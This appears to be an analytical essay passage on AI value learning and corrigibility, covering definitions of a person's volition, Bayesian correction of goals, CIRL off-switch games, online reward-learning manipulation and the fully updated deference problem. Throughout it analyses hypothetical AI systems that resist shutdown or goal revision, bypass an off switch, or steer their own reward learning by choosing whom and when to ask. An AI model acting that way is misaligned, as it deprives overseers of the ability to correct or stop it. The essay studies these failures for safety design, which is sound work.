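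On this view, designers should also want other sources of evidence. Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, reports that McGrath's later book takes as its working hypothesis that people can gain, or fail to gain, moral knowledge in all the same ways as ordinary empirical knowledge. If so, a system that only checked its definition of volition for consistency would leave out evidence from observation.

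Value might instead depend on human responses, as humor does. A joke is funny if people tend to laugh at it in suitable conditions, even if one person doesn't. A definition of volition would then be wrong if it selected things that people would reject in suitable conditions. Yudkowsky seems closest to this view. He says all he can do is take the answer his own extrapolated volition would give and call it the right one. Some people think humans are too rotten to consult, and he replies that their picture of something better must also have come from a human mind.

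This explains why the potted plant is wrong, since people recoil from it and what its leaves indicate isn't a human response. It also explains why a system that drugs people into approving of it is wrong, provided that being drugged isn't a suitable condition. But people would have to agree on which conditions are suitable. The woman who left school at nine has never wanted more schooling, and those who disagree about her volition may be disagreeing about whether a childhood without school was a suitable condition for forming a view.

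The third possibility is that what is good for someone depends on that person's own attitudes. One definition could then be right for Nora and wrong for a neighbour who enjoys smoking and doesn't want to stop. A system could still make mistakes about Nora by misreading her, by miscalculating, or by giving her new attitudes and reporting them as ones she already had. But if her attitudes supported both endpoints equally, neither would be wrong for her, and Yudkowsky's willingness to accept either would be justified.

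This view also weakens one criticism of reflective equilibrium. In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), McPherson objects that the method aims to describe our moral sensibilities and so fails to explain how moral knowledge is possible. Rawls himself called the method a kind of psychology. But if Nora's good depends on her attitudes, a careful description of her sensibilities is most of what the system needs.

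The third view is hardest to accept in the case of the ashamed man. He wants his volition to leave out his attraction to men, and a definition based on the desires he wants to have would leave it out every time the system checked. Someone who thinks this definition is wrong for him could argue that any occasional suspicion he has that there is nothing to be ashamed of deserves more weight than he gives it. If he has no such suspicion, they would have to appeal to moral facts, to how people respond in better conditions, or to their own attitudes.

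## Can later evidence expose a wrong definition and correct it?

If a definition is self-consistent, only something outside it can show that it is wrong, and this helps only if the system using the definition responds. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed external reference semantics, a design for a system that would respond. The system treats its current goals as guesses about something outside itself, so the goals can be mistaken.

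### Goals that can be mistaken

An AI system that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to remove one. Letting them do so would leave it pursuing only two, which is worse by the standard of its current goals, even if the programmers added the extra goal by mistake.

Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, it refuses to revise its goal, because that would mean fewer copies. If he had made his own satisfaction the goal, it would plan to rewire his brain until he was satisfied. A better-designed AI would accept that he had meant something else, but it might destroy the American Midwest before he finished explaining. In the last version, the AI takes into account that it has been wrong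 about its goals before. It asks him first, because a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

This last AI has a concept of what it ought to be doing, which Yudkowsky calls Friendliness, and a separate description of what Friendliness probably involves. The description can be wrong. The AI treats what the programmers say as evidence about Friendliness itself and uses it to correct the description.

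Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. Yudkowsky pictures 100,000 possible worlds and divides them by what a programmer says about the action:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer disapproves | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where the action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where it is not | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Probability that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

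One disapproving remark from a programmer makes it 99.90 per cent likely that the action is not Friendly, although the AI started out fairly confident that it was. Silence makes it slightly more likely that the action is Friendly, because the AI expects programmers to speak up more often when something is wrong. These figures are based on the assumption that a programmer would condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 cases.

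Doubt about its goals also gives the AI a reason to keep taking in new information. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of those goals, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually affects every option equally, so it does not change the choice. But it counts against any action that would cut the AI off from further information, because the AI could then no longer correct the description.

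Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough to produce this behaviour. If the number attached to "buy the cigarettes" rises whenever Nora presses a button, the system may pursue button presses instead, and Yudkowsky warns that calling the number a probability doesn't make it one. The system's guesses also need a fact to be right or wrong about. Whether Nora will regret a cigarette is a fact outside the system, but it is less clear that any such fact settles whether regret defines her volition. We can assume for now that one definition is right and that at least some people can recognise what it implies.

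### What one label can do

The café's system gave probabilities of 0.5 to what a customer picks, 0.3 to what she would pick if informed and 0.2 to what she endorses on reflection. A hundred cups of tea left these numbers where they were. Nora's case can change them, because she picks the cigarette with all the facts in front of her but on reflection would rather go without. Suppose a trainer labels her case "no cigarette", and the system assumes as before that 5 per cent of labels are wrong. The probability of the reflective definition becomes

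$$\frac{0.2\times 0.95}{0.2\times 0.95+0.8\times 0.05}=\frac{0.19}{0.23}\approx 0.83$$

If the trainer instead goes by people's present choices, the label is "cigarette", and the same calculation gives about 0.01.

| Candidate definition | Before the label | After "no cigarette" | After "cigarette" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she picks | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| What she would pick if informed | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
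| What she endorses on reflection | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

If the reflective definition is right, the "cigarette" label has made the system worse. More labels from the same trainer won't help, because the system allows for random slips, but this trainer will make the same mistake about every smoker. After ten smokers, it would take ten correct labels just to bring the reflective definition back to 0.2. The trainer's idea of wanting came from certain cases, perhaps ordinary shopping, and labels based on that idea confirm it whether or not those were the right cases.

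The system would do better if it allowed for trainers who go by present choices no matter what volition really is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to a trainer being like this. After one "cigarette" label, the probability of the reflective definition falls to about 0.08, and more such labels from the same trainer never push it below about 0.07. A single "no cigarette" from a second trainer would then raise it to about 0.5, if the two trainers' habits are independent.

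Later evidence can therefore correct a wrong definition only if four conditions hold:

- The right definition is in the hypothesis space.
- A case turns up on which the right and wrong definitions disagree.
- The evidence about that case doesn't depend on the definition under test.
- The system still accepts correction when the evidence arrives.

### A definition the system never considered

If the system had started with only the first two definitions in the table, it would have given the reflective definition a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no label could raise it above zero. The system would treat even a thousand labels of "no cigarette" as a thousand slips.

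Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a gap like this can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to serve a person's reward function without knowing exactly what it is, and treats the person's instructions as evidence about it. In Carey's simplest game, the system chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

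A system with this error prefers the risky option whatever it learns from the person. In 5 per cent of all games, the error coincides with the bad outcome, and the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and the person can never gain more than 2 in a game, so they lose on average whatever instructions they give. Adding an off switch that the system may choose to obey changes nothing, because the system calculates that switching off would forgo a gain of 54.

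If the programmers hard-wire the system to obey the switch, the person can gain 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will bypass the switch if it can. Rewarding the system generously for shutting down doesn't help either, because then it also shuts down when it is working properly. Carey concludes that designers should want a small, separate shutdown module that they can check thoroughly and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

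Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who developed the framework, proved theorems showing that if a system's beliefs about the person's values are correct given its evidence, departing from instructions does no harm on average. Carey accepts the theorems but points out that an off switch is for occasions when something has gone wrong, possibly with the system's beliefs themselves.

A system could watch for signs that it has missed something. If slips happen 5 per cent of the time, a system that counts a thousand slips in a thousand labels should suspect an error. Milli and colleagues suggested a similar check, in which the system obeys for a while, tests whether its model predicts the person's instructions, and keeps obeying if the model fails. Carey's counterexample is a system that can't tell two actions apart. Suppose Nora's shopping system has a single catalogue entry, "nicotine", for both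 cigarettes and patches. Each week she asks for patches and the system records "nicotine", so its predictions are perfect, but it sends cigarettes when it takes over the shopping.

Others propose giving some probability to every definition that a computer program could express. This would include the right one, if a program can express it, but nobody could do the calculation in practice. The designers would also have to specify what people would say and do if each definition were right, or no evidence could favour one over another. A system that considers too narrow a range of definitions may be uncertain about the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences, and so plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, unsure only which colour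 that is.

### Feedback that leaves the answer open

A system may have the right definition among its candidates and never encounter a case that favours it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out exactly how much can remain undecided after a person has given all the feedback they can. They assume that to value an outcome, you multiply the amount of each feature by how much the person likes it, then add up the results. The person's feedback follows the same formula but uses the amounts the person believes are present.

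Suppose the only features in Nora's case are relief from craving and setbacks to her wish to stop smoking. On every day that a trainer has seen, she had one unit of each, and the trainer scored the day −2. Relief could be worth 3 and a setback −5, relief 0 and a setback −2, or relief −2 and a setback 0. All three pairs of values fit every score. But a nicotine patch brings relief without a setback, so it would be worth 3, 0 or −2 depending on which pair is right.

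In general, the ambiguity that remains is

$$\mathrm{Amb}=\Lambda(\ker(\mathcal{E})\cap\mathcal{V})$$

Here 𝒱 contains the values the system considers possible, and ker(ℰ) contains the changes to those values that would not affect any of the person's feedback. One such change raises the worth of relief by 1 and lowers that of setbacks by 1. Λ translates these changes into differences in the value of real outcomes. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the person believes they have seen can be scaled and added to produce every combination that can really occur. A single day with two units of relief and one setback would be enough to remove it here, even if the trainer never saw a patch.

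An AI system can correct for a trainer's mistake about what happened if it takes into account what the trainer believed. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video approved when a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp a ball, though the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for their false belief could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and learn to grasp.

The result requires a known model of the person's beliefs, or one flexible enough to represent anything the true model could. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical. They also point out that a belief model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits but is useless, because anyone who could measure that feature would already know the answer. The method recovers the values behind the trainer's feedback, so if those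 values include the idea that people want whatever they pick, it will recover that idea too.

### Learners that choose their own evidence

A system that learns while it acts can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent will give a definite answer, which the child adopts. Banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high score asks the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1, because that still leaves 9. The child is choosing which answer to hear rather than finding out which career is right. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already described value-updating agents as selecting their future values.

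Armstrong and colleagues tested simple learning agents on a small grid. The money, the stethoscope and the father were each one step from the start, and the mother was two steps away. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's model of the world already implied this. But its goal changed only when it asked. Until then it counted banking and medicine as equally likely to be right, so it avoided both parents and went straight for the money. It gave itself a score of 4.9. By the correct standard it had earned −0.1, and going for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

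A learner can also go wrong without shifting the average result. In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, so the agent's only reason to prefer one parent was distance. It asked the father, who was closer, and expected to score 5.2. Because the parents disagreed half the time, its true average score was 2.45.

Nora's system has similar opportunities. Selling her cigarettes is easier than helping her stop, and what she says she wants depends on whether she is craving one. A system that scores itself by whichever definition her answers support could get a better score by asking at eleven in the morning, when she is craving a cigarette, or by not asking at all. It could do this without lying to her or pressuring her.

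Armstrong and colleagues suggest making the goal depend on something that the agent can't change. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. It could write the note itself. But if we tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own note achieves nothing. In the experiments, agents built this way went straight to the right square when their model already implied the mother's answer. When it didn't, they went to ask her, or asked the father, who was closer, if the parents were sure to agree.

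The mother's answer was the one that counted because the researchers had made her the standard. This remedy prevents the agent from choosing between parents, but somebody still has to choose, and the remedy would protect a wrong choice as firmly as a correct one. For Nora, the designers would have to decide whether the standard is what she would have said at eleven or at bedtime if the system had never spoken to her.

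Fully protecting the definition from manipulation would also prevent people from correcting it later. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. To prevent that, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers hope for a compromise, a process that is nearly impossible to steer but that people can still modify.

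### Mistakes that everyone shares

A second trainer helped in Nora's case because the two trainers' habits were independent. A hundred trainers would be little better than one if they all grew up believing that people want whatever they ask for.

The same problem affects the figures for approval and disapproval. A young AI would believe that programmers are reliable mainly because programmers told it so. Yudkowsky considers this circular reasoning harmless as long as the claim is true, but he points out that it limits how far the AI can trust the programmers. The AI might read about human nature and conclude that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are badly deluded. No assurance from them could then raise its confidence in anything they say above 99.8 per cent, because deluded programmers would give the same assurance.

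If the programmers made an honest mistake about one question, their advice on how to detect errors may still be sound, and the AI can use it to look for other mistakes. A deliberate lie is much worse, because the liars may also have tampered with the methods for catching lies. A shared assumption about wanting creates a similar problem, though nobody intends it, because the people who label Nora's case under that assumption would also rely on it when they checked the labels.

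Evidence about where an assumption came from might expose such an error without relying on anyone's labels. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without regard to whether they were true. It adapts an example in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but the person has lost their reason for holding it.

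Suppose historians showed that people came to treat a spoken request as what someone wants mainly because this made bargains easier to enforce. A system could reasonably become less confident that volition is present choice, even if every trainer still insisted on it. But the discovery wouldn't show which definition to use instead, and the alternatives may have equally doubtful origins. The most ambitious arguments that question values because of their origins apply to all our values, including any we might use to choose a new definition.

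Dale and Saad argue that a system can't avoid considering evidence about origins by aiming at human preferences, because people may prefer it to take that evidence into account. They accept that the standing of these arguments is extremely controversial. They warn that a system that ignores all of them will keep errors that everyone shares, while one that learns to discard favouritism towards our own species might go on to discard the special concern people have for friends and family. Withholding the arguments during training could also fail, because the system might meet them later and change its values then, or infer from their absence that somebody had something to hide. These risks seem a good reason to let evidence about origins reduce a system's confidence in its definition, but not replace the definition without further support.

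### Will the system still accept correction?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why a system that is unsure what people want may not let them switch it off, even though they know something it doesn't. Suppose a system has three candidate goals and is acting on one of them when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It infers that this goal is wrong and that each of the other two has a 50 per cent chance of being right. It could act on a compromise between those two, or it could shut down and let people pursue whichever goal is right.

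Suppose, with invented figures, that the compromise would score 0.4 whichever goal turned out to be right, while people left to themselves would score 0.7. The system then prefers to shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal for a score of 0.95. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. If learning eventually leaves doubt that no evidence can remove, the system averages over the goals that remain possible and acts as if it had a single fixed goal.

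Making the system believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people wouldn't help, because shutting down is attractive to it only if people's behaviour depends on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. We would want the system to believe that its conclusions about its own goals will be worse than what people would do without it, even after it has allowed for that fact, but nobody has shown how to build in this belief. Arbital compares it to a puzzle in which Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one.

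Defenders of learning under uncertainty reply that the argument depends on a separate mistake. If the right goal is among the candidates and the system reasons well, then when it predicts that staying on will serve people better, it is probably correct, and people lose nothing by its refusal to be switched off. Resistance does harm when the system has the wrong candidates or reasons badly, and those problems would need solving anyway. This reply is largely right, but it does little to reassure someone who wants to switch the system off because they suspect that its candidates are wrong. A system with the wrong candidates has no way to account for that possibility.

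The defenders have a stronger point about timing. A system with a lot left to learn may defer for years, and people could use those years to improve its account of what they want. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system shuts down on request under certain conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. But people switch things off by mistake, and they notice things that the machine missed, so the second condition would fail just when the person had seen the first sign of trouble.

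Uncertainty about the state of the world cannot replace uncertainty about goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a no-go theorem for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, an agent receives no reward after it is switched off but still receives a positive reward in states that people regard as catastrophic. The reward alone therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer being off, however unsure it is about which state it is in.

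Current models don't usually decide whether to accept new training, because developers retrain them. In the trading-crew experiment, Baines and colleagues showed that a small share of contrary examples can largely overturn a motive a model has already learned. But the examples would have worked just as well if the earlier motive had been the right one, so the accuracy of this kind of correction depends on the accuracy of the labels.

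### Asking, stopping and the Last Judge

Soares proposes ambiguity identification, in which a system notices what its training left unclear and asks about it. This would deliberately supply cases that distinguish the definitions. To estimate when a question is worthwhile, suppose the system scores 1 for acting on the right definition and 0 otherwise. With its original probabilities, it would buy Nora's cigarette and have a 0.8 chance of being right. Asking someone whose answers are 95 per cent reliable would raise that chance to 0.95, so it should ask unless the interruption would lower the score by more than 0.15. Asking raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.95 for the stale carrot cake, where all three definitions disagree, but gains nothing for a cup of tea.

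This partly answers Soares's worry that a system might waste its operators' time on trivial questions, since it could ask the most valuable ones first. But a system using this method would neglect possibilities it considers unlikely. If a definition has a probability below 5 per cent, one answer with a 5 per cent error rate can't change what the system does, so asking looks pointless. A system that thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that happy people need brains would never ask about it, unless it counted being wrong about this as much worse than other mistakes. After a single "cigarette" label from the wrong trainer, the probability of the reflective definition falls to 0.01, so the system has no reason to ask anyone else about Nora. It should therefore consult several independent people before it becomes confident.

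Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses a different source of doubt. The system treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as an instruction for every situation. If the café's designers wrote "bring customers what they order" while thinking about tea, the system would rely on that goal for tea and be careful with Nora. This is a sensible way to keep considering other definitions in unfamiliar cases. But the system still has to recognise that Nora's case is unfamiliar, and a shopping system might classify her as an ordinary customer with a list.

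Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal adds some protection for when these methods fail. The system is to stop or call a programmer when a volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, so that any failure at that stage is visible and harmless. This safeguard works when the system is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong. After the misleading label, Nora's system assigns a 99 per cent probability to the cigarette being her volition, so nothing prompts it to stop.

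He also wants the system to be slow to accept a "yes" and to listen carefully for a "no", so that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If Nora's system counted objections five times as heavily as support, a 0.2 probability that she doesn't want the cigarette would outweigh a 0.8 probability that she does. If the probability that she doesn't want it were only 0.01, the extra weight wouldn't change the result. Someone also has to decide which option counts as the "no". If the system has delivered cigarettes every week for ten years, stopping the deliveries is arguably the bigger intervention.

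Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might choose a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. This check doesn't depend on how confident the system is. A judge who saw that the universe would be turned into paperclips could stop it, even if nobody had thought of the error beforehand. Yudkowsky presents the Last Judge as something his theory might turn out to require, and says it would be hard to set up safely.

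A single bit gives the programmers little information about what went wrong. If the café's system had been acting on what customers pick and the judge returned 0, the other two definitions would both remain possible, at 0.6 and 0.4, and the programmers would have to find the fault themselves. The judge may also reject a good outcome out of shock. Yudkowsky imagines a judge faced with weeping parents whose infants have grown into strange minds, along with wise philosophical arguments that this was right. He doubts that anyone would answer ten such questions correctly.

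The judge also relies on a definition of volition. A judge who had struggled for years to quit smoking might reject a future in which Nora still gets her cigarettes, while one who enjoyed smoking might see nothing wrong with it.
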